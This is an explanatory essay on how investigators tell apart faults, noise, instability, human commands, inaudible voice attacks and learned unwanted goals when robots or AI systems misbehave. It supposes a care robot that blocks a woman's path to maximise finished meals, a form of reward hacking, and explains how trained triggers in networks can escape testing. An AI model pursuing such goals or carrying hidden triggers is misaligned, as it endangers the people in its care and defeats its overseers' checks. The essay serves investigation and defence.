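# Telling purpose from malfunction in robots and AI systems

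## Faults, errors and the explanations an investigator must tell apart

Engineers call unexpected behaviour in a robot or an AI system an anomaly until they know its cause. Attribution is the work of finding out which component, person or program caused the behaviour, and why. Two engineering traditions supply most of the methods. Dependability engineering concerns computers that people must be able to rely on, and for a long time it dealt mainly with accidents. Computer security deals with people who attack systems. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, describe the two fields as following distinct but converging paths, as dependability engineers came to accept that accidents were only part of their problem. Research on AI has since added the possibility that a machine does harm because the harmful act serves a goal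 it acquired in training.

All of these causes can produce the same visible movement, and telling them apart will become a bigger problem. More robots will mean more accidents, as Grieman points out in *How do we investigate when a robot causes an accident?*, and the more complex a robot is, the harder it is to understand why something went wrong.

### A care robot and six explanations

In an invented case, a one-armed care robot stands beside a woman's chair and helps her with meals. It has a camera, microphones and a force sensor in its wrist. A language model turns what people say into tasks for the arm, and staff at the company that supplies the robot can take over the arm over the internet. The woman's son comes in and says something to her. Within a second, the arm swings towards her and stops a few centimetres from her face. She is unhurt. Her son is sure the robot reacted to him.

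A similar case appeared earlier in RoboTIPS, a research project on accident investigation for social robots. bidt's *Responsible Robotics* retells the project's scenario, in which an elderly relative lies unconscious on the floor while her care robot bumps aimlessly back and forth.

At least six explanations fit what the son saw. One is that the robot worked as its makers built it, on an input they did not foresee. Perhaps he said "she can have that now" about a letter, and the language model turned the remark into an instruction to hand over the cup. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a way to state this exactly. He writes the safety requirement on a machine-learning system M as a contract:

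for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract requires the output to satisfy the guarantees G whenever an input meets the assumptions A about the surroundings. The robot's guarantee might be that its hand never moves fast near a face. Every part of the robot is in working order whether or not the son's remark meets A. The remark falls outside A if the engineers assumed a single speaker in the room, and the contract then doesn't cover what follows. If they allowed for visitors, the remark falls inside A, and the swing exposes a shortcoming in the trained model, which Burton calls an insufficiency.

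Most people would suspect a hardware or software fault. A worn joint sensor might report that the arm is further from the woman than it is. Software of this kind can also have defects in many places. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 real faults in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. They sorted the faults into 34 types and attribute the difference from ordinary software to an agent's need to run a language model at its core, keep track of its state over many rounds of action, and call on outside tools.

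Random noise is a brief disturbance, such as a power spike on a sensor cable, that corrupts a reading and is gone by the time a technician arrives. Instability is a property of a feedback loop in which the arm drifts a little, the controller corrects too hard, and each further correction makes the deviation larger. Somebody may also have told the arm to move, perhaps an operator at the company who misjudged the camera picture or an intruder with the operator's password.

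The remaining explanation is that the control software was pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have. Suppose its makers trained it to maximise the number of finished meals. It may have learned that a person who stays in the chair finishes more often, and that a visitor's voice usually comes just before the person gets up. Swinging the arm across her path would then serve the goal, and the son's voice would explain why the arm moved when it did.

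More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In Grieman's example, a robot "trips" on a carpet, which its designers never planned for. The cause is partly inside the machine and partly outside it.

### Fault, error and failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" nearly interchangeably, but Avižienis and colleagues separate them by their place in a chain of causes. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, which is what the son saw. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory for the elbow's angle. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error, such as the worn sensor that supplied the number. The wording is deliberately cautious, which is useful here because anyone who names a fault has already made a judgement about causes.

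The chain from fault to failure often stops early. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never affect the system's behavior, because the program overwrites the wrong number before using it or a spare sensor compensates for the error. A robot can therefore carry the same fault for years before anyone sees a failure.

Chains also run from one component to the next, since the failure of a part counts as a fault for the system that contains it. Qantas flight 72 is an example. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending intermittent false flight data to other systems. Two minutes later, false spikes in the data for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets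 the air, led the flight control computers to command the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. In the taxonomy's terms, the reference unit failed, and its failure was an external fault for the flight control computers. The false angle they used was an error, and the dive was the resulting failure. A passenger who knew only that the plane had dived could easily have thought a pilot caused it.

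Other literature uses the words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error and an error can be a human action. This nearly reverses the order, and an investigator who mixes the two vocabularies in an accident report can name the wrong cause.

A system can also fail while doing exactly what its specification requires. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault and acknowledge that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", since people may recognise them only from their consequences. If the robot's specification sets no speed limit near a face, the swing complied with it, and the fault is in the specification itself.

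### Whose intention

The taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, inside the system or outside it, and from nature or from people. Each viewpoint has two options, which would give 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 as likely.

Two of the viewpoints concern purpose. A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm. A non-malicious human fault is non-deliberate if the person made a mistake without being aware of it, and deliberate if the person meant to do what they did but decided badly. An engineer who mistypes the arm's speed limit introduces a non-deliberate fault. If she knowingly raises the limit because meals were taking too long, the fault is deliberate but not malicious. An intruder who raises it to frighten the woman introduces a malicious fault.

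These are all human intentions. Avižienis and colleagues mention a machine with purposes of its own only in passing, when they cite HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the challenges that might arrive unexpectedly.

Work on AI failures has used "intentional" in several incompatible ways. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines an intentional failure as one that an adversary causes. Its unintended failures include reward hacking, in which a system trained by rewards scores well in a way its designers did not want. When the care robot blocks the woman's path to get its meals finished, that failure would also be unintended, even though the movement served an end. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reserves "intentional" for failures that someone causes deliberately but without malice,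 so it puts an intruder's attack in a different class.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks drawn from existing frameworks, avoids some of this confusion by recording separately whether a human or an AI system causes a risk and whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Under this scheme, an AI system can be classed as causing a risk intentionally.

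"Malfunction" is no safer as a label, because it does not rule out a goal. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 classes hallucinations and faulty code as malfunctions and, as ASIS International notes, also includes the hypothesised loss of control over AI systems. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes the same grouping. Grieman rules out a goal in advance. She writes that robots "don't have motives" and that the proper question is why a robot made a decision given its inputs. That rule is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but for a machine whose behaviour comes from training, it excludes one of the six explanations before anyone has looked at the evidence, including any evidence that the system knew its act went against its user's wishes. It seems better to leave the possibility open and to state each time whether the intention in question is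 the designer's, the operator's, an intruder's or the system's own.

### Why the repair depends on the cause

The company that supplies the robot has to do something before the next meal, and what it should do differs with the explanation.

| Explanation | Repair that fits it |
|---|---|
| Correct operation on an unforeseen input | Retrain the model on visitors' remarks, or restrict what speech can make the arm do |
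| Hardware or software fault | Replace the sensor or correct the program |
| Random noise | Shield the cable, and discard isolated readings that make no physical sense |
| Instability | Retune the controller |
| Operator's command | Retrain the operator, or improve the camera view and the controls |
| Intruder's command | Close the route of access and change the passwords |
| Pursuit of an unwanted goal | Change the training that produced the goal, and limit the arm until tests show that the goal has gone |

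Installing a new sensor does not disable the intruder's password. Safety standards make part of this distinction. Burton notes that standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 deal with malfunctions, meaning random hardware faults and systematic errors. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, deals, in Burton's account, with systems whose capabilities fall short on certain inputs. A company could fully meet the standards on malfunction and still have a robot that misunderstands the son.

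Even plain faults need different remedies. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reliably reproduce its activation and elusive if they can't. Elusive software faults look so much like temporary physical disturbances that their taxonomy classes both as intermittent faults. Returning the system to an earlier state and trying again often gets past an elusive fault, but it doesn't help with a solid design fault. A duplicate computer running the same program doesn't help either, because it would make the same mistake. A solid design fault calls for a backup that was designed separately.

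Engineers can sometimes make a good repair without knowing what started the problem. The Qantas investigators never found out what triggered the false values. FlightGlobal reports that a software or hardware fault, environmental factors and electromagnetic interference were each probably not the trigger. But the investigators found a design limitation in the flight computers that let the false values through, and Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the manufacturer redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm. Similarly, a fixed limit on the arm's speed near people would make the care robot safer under most of the six explanations. It would protect less against an intruder who can rewrite the software that contains the limit.

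### Weighing one explanation against another

Expert reports often describe a finding as "consistent with" some account of events. Champod and colleagues (2016), in a primer on forensic evidence, object to this phrase, using the example of glass fragments on a suspect's clothes. An expert who calls the fragments consistent with the broken window addresses only one version of events. The balanced statement is that the fragments are more likely to turn up if the suspect broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. The arm's timing is consistent with both a command and a fault, so the phrase does not help an investigator choose between them.

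Invented numbers make the comparison exact. Take only two explanations, a command and a hardware or software fault, and suppose that before considering the timing an investigator gives the command a probability of 10% and the fault 90%. The odds for a command are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that the arm would move within a second of the son's remark with probability 0.9 if someone had sent a command in response to the conversation, and with probability 0.05 if a fault had struck at an arbitrary moment. Dividing 0.9 by 0.05 gives 18, the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

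1/9 × 18 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 for a command, a probability of about 67%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such incidents, commands would cause 100 and faults would cause 900, and the timing would match in 90 of the command cases and 45 of the fault cases.

An observation that is equally likely under both explanations should not change an investigator's estimate of how likely each one is. The son may add that the arm went fast and straight for her face, which frightened him and seemed aimed. If commands and faults each produce such a movement seven times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an investigator who put the probability of a command at 10% before hearing this should keep it at 10%, however vivid the account is.

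The figure of 0.05 is doubtful because it assumes a quiet room. If the mother and son had been chatting for an hour, half of all random movements might fall within a second of a remark. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 18 to 1.8, and the probability of a command would be about 17%.

Leaving out a rival explanation also distorts the answer. Suppose the investigator adds the misunderstood remark about the letter and starts with 10% for a command, 10% for a misunderstanding and 80% for a fault. A misunderstanding would also make the arm move right after the son spoke, again with probability 0.9. Out of 1,000 incidents, the arm would move at that moment in 90 command cases, 90 misunderstandings and 40 faults. The probability of a command falls from 67% to 41%, the same as that of a misunderstanding. More precise timing will not separate the two, but a record of what reached the robot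 through its network connection might.

Published tallies of AI risks can't supply an investigator's starting probabilities. In the March 2026 version of their repository, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Those shares count how often existing frameworks describe each kind of risk, not how often a robot's arm moves for a given reason.

Operating records are more useful where they exist. The failure mode in the Qantas reference unit had appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation, FlightGlobal reports, and two of the three were in the same unit. That repetition would be very unlikely if all units were equally at risk, which suggests that this one had a weakness of its own. The investigators concluded that a rare trigger had probably acted on a "marginal susceptibility". They judged that the trigger was probably not electromagnetic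 interference. Speculation had long centred on a nearby naval radio station, especially after a reference unit on a second Qantas flight malfunctioned in the same area that December, as Australian Aviation recounts.

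## Behaviour that follows a voice or another stimulus

The woman's son believes that his voice set off the arm. Smart speaker owners can have the same suspicion when the device lights up during a conversation, and researchers have measured how often speech is the cause. A trigger is an input, such as a spoken word, that reliably sets off a particular behaviour. One movement after one remark does not establish a trigger, because the robot may have moved whatever anyone said.

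### How a wake-word detector decides

A smart speaker or phone processes sound all the time but should act only after its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Its software scores how closely the sound matches the wake word and compares the score with a threshold.

Apple described the "Hey Siri" detector in a technical article in 2017. The software cuts the microphone signal into frames of about a hundredth of a second. A small neural network takes about twenty frames at a time and estimates which of some twenty classes of sound they contain. A second step adds up these estimates along the phrase:

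F(i,t) = max{ s(i) + F(i,t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1,t−1) } + q(i,t)

F(i,t) is the score for having reached position i in the phrase at frame t, and q(i,t) measures how well the current sound fits that position. The person is either still on the same sound, with a penalty s, or has moved on from the previous one, with a penalty m, and F(i,t) is calculated from whichever option scores better. The score for the whole phrase is the value at its last position. "Hey, seriously" contains many of the same sounds as the phrase, in the same order, so it can score highly too.

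A mumbled "Hey Siri" in a noisy kitchen may well score lower than a clear "seriously" from an actor on television. When scores overlap like this, no threshold separates the genuine commands from the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more mumbled commands but also lets in more television. Fall detectors have the same trade-off. In *costream* (2025), a study of how to evaluate them, one detector caught 74.8% of falls and raised 0.35 false alarms an hour at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 94% and raised 3.41 false alarms an hour.

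Developers therefore decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares detectors at 0.1 false alarms an hour, while *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) uses a limit of 0.5 an hour when choosing the threshold.

The threshold can also change from moment to moment. If a sound narrowly misses Apple's normal threshold, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, in case the user repeats the phrase. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained access to the internal software of an Amazon Echo and found that it accepted a wake word at a score above 0.57, or above 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call. A speaker with no fault can therefore respond to a sound and then ignore the same sound a minute later.

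### The Alexa laughter of March 2018

In early March 2018, owners of Echo speakers complained that the devices were laughing. BNN (2018) reported that some laughs followed unrelated commands and others came unprompted. The order of events in one user's account, quoted by NPR (2018), makes the laugh sound like defiance. The user had been trying to turn off some lights that kept coming back on. After the third request, Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant, stopped responding and gave an "evil laugh".

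Amazon said that in rare circumstances Alexa mistook other speech for the command "Alexa, laugh" (Fortune, 2018). Laughing on request was an ordinary function, so the device was carrying out a command it had wrongly recognised. In the terminology of faults and failures, the false recognition was the error and the laugh was the failure.

The user with the lights had presumably already said "Alexa", so a single misrecognised command would explain the laugh. An unprompted laugh requires more errors. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon had added a second check of the wake word on its servers in May 2017, so background speech would have had to pass both checks and then resemble "laugh".

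Amazon disabled the short phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which has more sounds that must match in order. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. This helps with diagnosis by showing which request the system registered. After the update, a laugh without the announcement would have pointed to some other cause.

Some complaints don't fit Amazon's explanation well. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) noted that the company had not explained how the mistake arose or addressed complaints about laughter without any voice prompt. Language Log's *Alexa laughs* quotes an owner who did not hear the chime that followed accidental wake-ups. But these owners were recalling a surprising moment, and may not have remembered what they or the television had just said. Amazon's explanation is convincing for the laughs that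 followed a command and plausible for the unprompted ones, though there is little public evidence about those.

### How often speakers wake by accident

Two teams measured accidental activation in 2020 by playing recorded speech to groups of smart speakers. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded the speakers' activation lights, and the subtitles showed whether anyone had said the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. The team found no sign of undocumented wake words, though many of the passages that activated a speaker did not clearly resemble its wake word.

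Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, each with a light sensor on its indicator. They played 24-hour samples of television, news and read speech twice each. Two reviewers checked every activation to confirm that nobody had said the wake word or a related word. Across 312 hours of distinct English-language audio, the team found 9 accidental triggers for Apple's HomePod, 23 for Google's Home Mini, 100 for the wake word "Alexa" and 198 for Microsoft's Cortana. "A lesson" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* both woke Alexa, and "OK, cool" woke the Google speaker. Server checks caught nearly all of Cortana's accidental triggers but missed about half of those for some other wake words.

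The two teams disagree on how repeatable such activations are. Dubois and colleagues replayed the passages ten more times on most devices and found that the majority of activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of all runs. Schönherr and colleagues report that about 75% of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of ten replays. Part of the difference is probably because Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that worked at least once when replayed. The devices may also have changed. Some passages that woke the Echo Dots in most runs in November 2019 had largely stopped doing so by February 2020, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that the wake-word detection had adapted.

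These measurements describe devices that are now more than six years old. Later figures do not update them directly because they count different things, and none of those below is a rate per hour. In a month-long study in older people's homes, *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), Alexa activated by mistake in 15 of 2,552 exchanges (0.6%). *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) evaluates a filter on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 (36%) were unintentional. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) gives a share of 70.56%, but it covers only utterances that a mobile assistant could not handle, with each distinct utterance counted once.

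Some newer systems don't need a wake word for at least part of a conversation, so the software must work out from context whether anyone is addressing it. Sowański, Leszczyński and colleagues (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, tested a general speech model from OpenAI on this task. It answered almost every remark meant for it, but stayed silent for only 18.6% of other speech, producing 516.6 false responses an hour. The conversations were synthetic, and small models the team trained for the task did far better. The result still matters for the care robot, because it can mistake a remark about a letter for a task if nothing filters the speech first.

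### Commands that bystanders do not hear

People can also deliberately wake a device with sounds that resemble its wake word. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that every assistant it tested responded to at least one imitation, although a person in the room might also recognise the imitation.

Other commands are imperceptible to the people present. DolphinAttack (2017) sent commands to voice assistants as sound too high-pitched for people to hear, and Light Commands (2020) sent them with light aimed at the microphone. In both, the microphone converted the signal into something the assistant treated as speech, and everything after the microphone worked normally. An onlooker who saw a device act in a silent room would reasonably suspect a fault, even though the device was obeying a command. Inspecting the motors and joint sensors would reveal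 no fault, but a recording of what the microphone received might reveal the command.

### Robots that move without an instruction

A robot may also act without any command. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six such trained models, including two versions of GR00T, which NVIDIA developed for humanoid robots. They used a simulated kitchen where an arm can perform ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Every condition used the same 200 starting scenes and random seeds, so only the instruction differed.

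The team counted a run as holding still if the arm completed no task, touched nothing and stayed within 5 cm of its starting position. With an empty instruction, none of the six models held still in any of its 200 runs. Most of them completed a task nobody had requested. The table gives the share of runs in which this happened for an empty instruction and for two meaningless ones.

| Model | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
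|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

SmolVLA still moved when the instruction was empty, despite its low figures. Its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 runs.

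Jang and colleagues trace this to the models' training data. Engineers train them on demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end when the task is done, and some engineers also remove the moments when the robot stands still, so the data contain no examples of waiting.

In the two GR00T models, where the team tested this, the instruction affected which task the robot did but not whether its arm started moving. Given the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the models carried out that task in 92% and 96% of runs. Given an impossible instruction, such as "paint the cabinet red", both models moved every time and completed some task in 61% and 73% of runs.

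A person who spoke to such a robot and saw it move would naturally credit the words with both. If the care robot's software activated a model like this whenever speech recognition produced any text, the son could have said almost anything and the arm would have moved. This is a conjecture about real robots, because Jang and colleagues used a single simulated kitchen layout and no physical machine. How much the words matter also varies with the scene. In a different set of scenes, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the object named in the instruction. Jang and colleagues report that the four models tested still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

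Jang and colleagues also tried three ways to keep the arm still. One was adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, which stopped none of the six models. Another was retraining one model on examples of holding still. It no longer completed tasks when given empty or meaningless instructions, but in two of three training runs the arm often drifted more than 5 cm.

The most effective method was a gate that computes the model's first movements twice, once with the instruction and once with an empty one, and lets the arm move only if the two differ by more than a threshold. This worked for five models. For π0.5, whose movements with and without an instruction were harder to tell apart, the gate blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let 34% of the "xxx" runs through. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off between missed commands and false starts as tuning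 a wake-word detector.

### Repeating, varying and removing the stimulus

The kitchen experiment is a good model for an investigation because the researchers changed one thing and kept everything else the same. An investigator can do much the same with the care robot after moving the woman out of its reach.

The investigator should first repeat the stimulus. A recording of the son's remark works better than asking him to say it again, since nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. The investigator should play it at the original loudness and from the original place, and restart the robot between trials or at least wait, because a sound that almost triggers a detector can make it more sensitive on the next trial, as with "Hey Siri".

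If the arm moves again, the investigator varies the stimulus to find out which part of it matters. The son might read out a shopping list, or someone else might speak his original words. A burst of noise at the same loudness tests whether any sound will do. If the arm responds only to the original sentence, but does so in several voices, the investigator checks the speech recognition and the language model. If it also moves when a door slams, the cause may be vibration or electrical interference.

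The investigator then removes the stimulus by disconnecting the microphone, because it can respond to ultrasound or to light aimed at it even when the room seems silent. Disconnecting the network as well rules out a remote operator. If an arm keeps swinging with both disconnected, it is not responding to anyone's voice.

Mixing trials with and without the remark in random order keeps the investigator from mistaking a gradual change, such as a warming motor, for an effect of the voice. Suppose the arm moves in 8 of 20 trials with the remark and in 1 of 20 without it. If the remark made no difference, at least eight of the nine movements would occur in trials with the remark only about 1% of the time. The investigator could then be fairly confident that the remark affects whether the arm moves.

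It would still be unclear why the voice matters. A misunderstood command and a learned habit of blocking visitors would both make the arm respond to the son. Varying the voice helps a little to distinguish these explanations, and changing what the robot stands to gain, as researchers do when they test a language model's motive, may help more.

### How often coincidence produces a match

Before any testing, it is worth calculating how often chance alone would produce what people saw. Suppose electrical noise makes the arm twitch at random, six times an hour on average, and people speak near it 20 times in that hour. An onlooker counts any twitch in the 10 seconds after an utterance as a response. If these windows do not overlap, they cover 200 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, and the expected number of matches is

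6 × 200 / 3,600 = 1/3

For events that occur independently at a constant average rate, the probability of no match is e^(−1/3), or about 72%, so the chance of at least one match is about 28%. Over five such hours that chance rises to 81%, so during an afternoon with a family, this robot will probably appear to respond to somebody.

Shortening the window to one second lowers the chance in a single hour to about 3%. The arm swung within a second of the son's remark, which is evidence against coincidence, but only if one second was the standard from the beginning. Someone who would have been just as impressed by a swing eight seconds later should use the longer window.

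### What a run of clean trials shows

Often the behaviour never comes back. Suppose the arm moves with probability p each time somebody plays the recording, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a movement is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is roughly 3 divided by n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After ten replays without the event, its probability could still be almost 30%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 replays. In the kitchen experiment, the rare event would have been an arm that held still. This happened in 0 of 200 trials, which gives a bound of 1.5%. Jang and colleagues report 1.9% because they used a somewhat more cautious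 formula.

A short test would miss many of the accidental activations that Dubois and colleagues found. If a passage wakes a speaker one time in five, there is about an 11% chance that ten replays won't wake it, and about a 50% chance that three won't. A technician who plays the son's remark three times without waking the speaker has therefore learned very little about whether the remark can wake it.

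The rule also works for rates, with hours in place of trials. Apple wants to estimate false-alarm rates as low as one a week. To show with 95% confidence that a detector does no worse than that, a test would need about 500 hours of audio without a false alarm, which helps explain why Apple's test recordings run to thousands of hours. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of different non-speech noises without activating any smart speakers, and they suggest that noise is less likely than speech to wake one. At the same confidence level, six hours without an activation show only that a given speaker's rate is below about one every two hours. Speech woke Alexa less often than that, about once in every three hours of different audio.

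### Triggers trained into a network

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test, and a trigger that a neural network has learned may be nothing like them. Someone who controls part of the training can teach a network to behave normally except when a chosen phrase or object appears. A network can also learn such an association by accident from its training data.

Jang and colleagues retrained models to give a special, harmless response to certain inputs, with little effect on their other behaviour. They replaced the instruction in about 15% of the training samples with an empty, vague or random one and made holding still the correct action. The retrained models stopped completing tasks when given such instructions. On ordinary instructions they succeeded in 91.5% to 95% of runs, compared with 92.5% for a model trained the same way without the replacements. A harmful response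 to a rare phrase could presumably be just as hard to detect in a test of everyday tasks.

Playing more remarks does not rule out a rare trigger. If an investigator plays 3,000 ordinary remarks and the arm stays still, the investigator can be fairly confident that at most one in a thousand such remarks would move it. But the trigger might be three particular words in a row. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such sequences, and playing them all at one a second would take more than 31,000 years. The trigger could also be a combination, such as a certain word while a red cup is in view. In that case, even a perfect recording of the son's voice would not move the arm unless the cup was back in view.

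Further training may also miss a trained trigger. When Jang and colleagues gave their retrained models instructions that named objects missing from the kitchen, the models still completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, close to the comparison model's 63.5%. The retraining had changed how the models responded to the kinds of input in the new samples but had little effect on their other responses. An investigator who suspects a trained trigger therefore does better to start from the incident than to try new phrases. If a trigger caused the swing, it was among the things the robot's sensors picked up just beforehand. The best test is to rebuild that scene as completely as possible, with the same people, objects and light, and with the robot's own audio if it saved any.

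## Unstable movement that looks deliberate

When a push disturbs a two-legged robot's balance, its software moves its legs and arms, sometimes violently, to restore it. In a security-camera video that spread at the start of September 2026, a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, pushes a humanoid robot, which then kicks and swings its arms at him. Many viewers joked that it had hit back, but the robot may have been trying to regain its balance.

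### What the Saratov video shows

The shop, Volga Store, presents the robot as a "technical consultant" named Syoma. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* describes footage in which a customer offers the robot his hand, gets no response and pushes its shoulder. An employee then appears to touch the robot's back. The robot takes up a fighting stance and kicks several times in the customer's direction, while the employee and a third man try to stop it. According to Charter 97's *Видеохит* (2026), the robot stopped only when an employee pressed the power button on its back.

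Written accounts of the clip disagree on details. In Infostart's version, for example, the man in black does the pushing. These accounts are therefore weak evidence for details as precise as timing.

Calling a robot's movement an "attack" implies that it was deliberate. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. It infers that the robot is an AI system from its "humanoid form and behavior", but acknowledges that somebody may have been controlling it remotely. A researcher counting AI incidents in that database could therefore include one that involved a remote-controlled machine.

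Nobody appears to have published an official cause. In a post quoted in Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*, the shop called the cause a mystery and joked that Syoma was undergoing a "restart of emotions". ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* lists a fault, a programmed routine, balance recovery and human control as open possibilities. The robot's model is also unconfirmed. Some reports guess that it is a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, which offers remote control and combat routines for that model. RTVI's *Цены на гуманоидных роботов в России обвалились на 42% за год* reports that a Russian seller of the basic G1 told a shopper that it works only under an operator's control.

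The scene may also have been staged. Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, and Tom's Guide both point to a woman behind the counter who hardly reacts. This is weak evidence, since a colleague who had seen the robot kick before might be just as calm. The shop's posting habits are stronger evidence. It published the clip itself (Monitor, *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko*, 2026) and regularly posts comic videos of Syoma, including a series about the robot going on dates.

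### How a robot recovers from a push

A humanoid robot measures its lean with an inertial sensor, which registers rotation and acceleration, and its posture with angle sensors in the joints. The control software uses these readings to calculate where the body is heading. The robot then shifts its trunk, swings its arms or takes a step to bring its body back over its feet, as Kiến Thức explains in its article on the Saratov case.

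Whether the robot has to step depends on how fast the push sets it moving. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a weight on top of a light leg, engineers calculate

ξ = x + v √(h/g)

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v is its speed, h is its height above the floor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The result, ξ, is the capture point. If the robot puts its foot there, its body comes to rest above the foot.

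A 100-newton push lasting 0.15 seconds gives a 35 kg robot, about the weight of a G1, a speed of about 0.43 metres a second. If the robot's centre of mass is 70 cm above the floor, the capture point moves about 11 cm. The robot can stop itself by pressing down with the edge of its foot if that edge is 15 cm away in the direction of the push, but if it is only 8 cm away, the robot must step. Swinging the arms helps a little, because the trunk turns the opposite way.

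A leg that shoots out just after a push can easily look like a kick. A recovery step goes in the direction of the fall, which is normally away from the person who pushed, but the Saratov robot moved towards the man who pushed it.

The timing doesn't fit balance recovery well either. Kiến Thức describes the robot swaying, stopping briefly and then setting off towards the customer. In the same simple model, a lean that the robot fails to correct grows about fortyfold in a second, so a robot that stands still for a second after a push has almost certainly recovered. Kiến Thức suggests that the push might have disturbed a sensor and sent the robot off in the wrong direction. That could explain why it walked towards the customer, but hardly why it took up a fighting stance first.

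### Wrong readings, weak motors and missing floors

Balance control can produce violent movement that nobody commanded. A tilt sensor that is wrong by three degrees makes an upright robot lean three degrees, and the robot has to keep stepping in that direction to avoid falling. A motor at its maximum torque can't deliver the whole correction. If the software adds up the shortfall over time, its command may be far too large once the motor catches up, and the limb overshoots.

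Losing contact with the floor can cause more dramatic movement. In July 2025, Cix Liv of REK, a robot-fighting company, posted a video of a Unitree robot that thrashed while hanging from a crane until the crane collapsed. Futurism reports that he blamed his team for running a "full body policy" while the robot's feet were off the floor. A policy here is the program, often a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

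His explanation makes mechanical sense. On the floor, pressing down with the front of the foot tips the body backwards. In the air, the same command turns the foot but hardly moves the body, so the lean remains and the controller keeps correcting it. Legs that carry no weight also move much faster than the controller is designed for. Their movement swings the robot on its cable, and the tilt sensor registers the swing as another fall. Dynamic Business likewise describes a feedback loop. In terms of Burton's contract, contact with the floor is one of the assumptions A, and the hanging robot did not meet it.

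Liv knew what his team had run, and he had little reason to invent a mistake of his own. But he also asked people to make the video go viral to pay for repairs, and Futurism could not tell whether the video was a publicity stunt. Ngo (2025) notes in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that nobody had independently verified the clip. Unitree did not reply to Fox News by the outlet's deadline.

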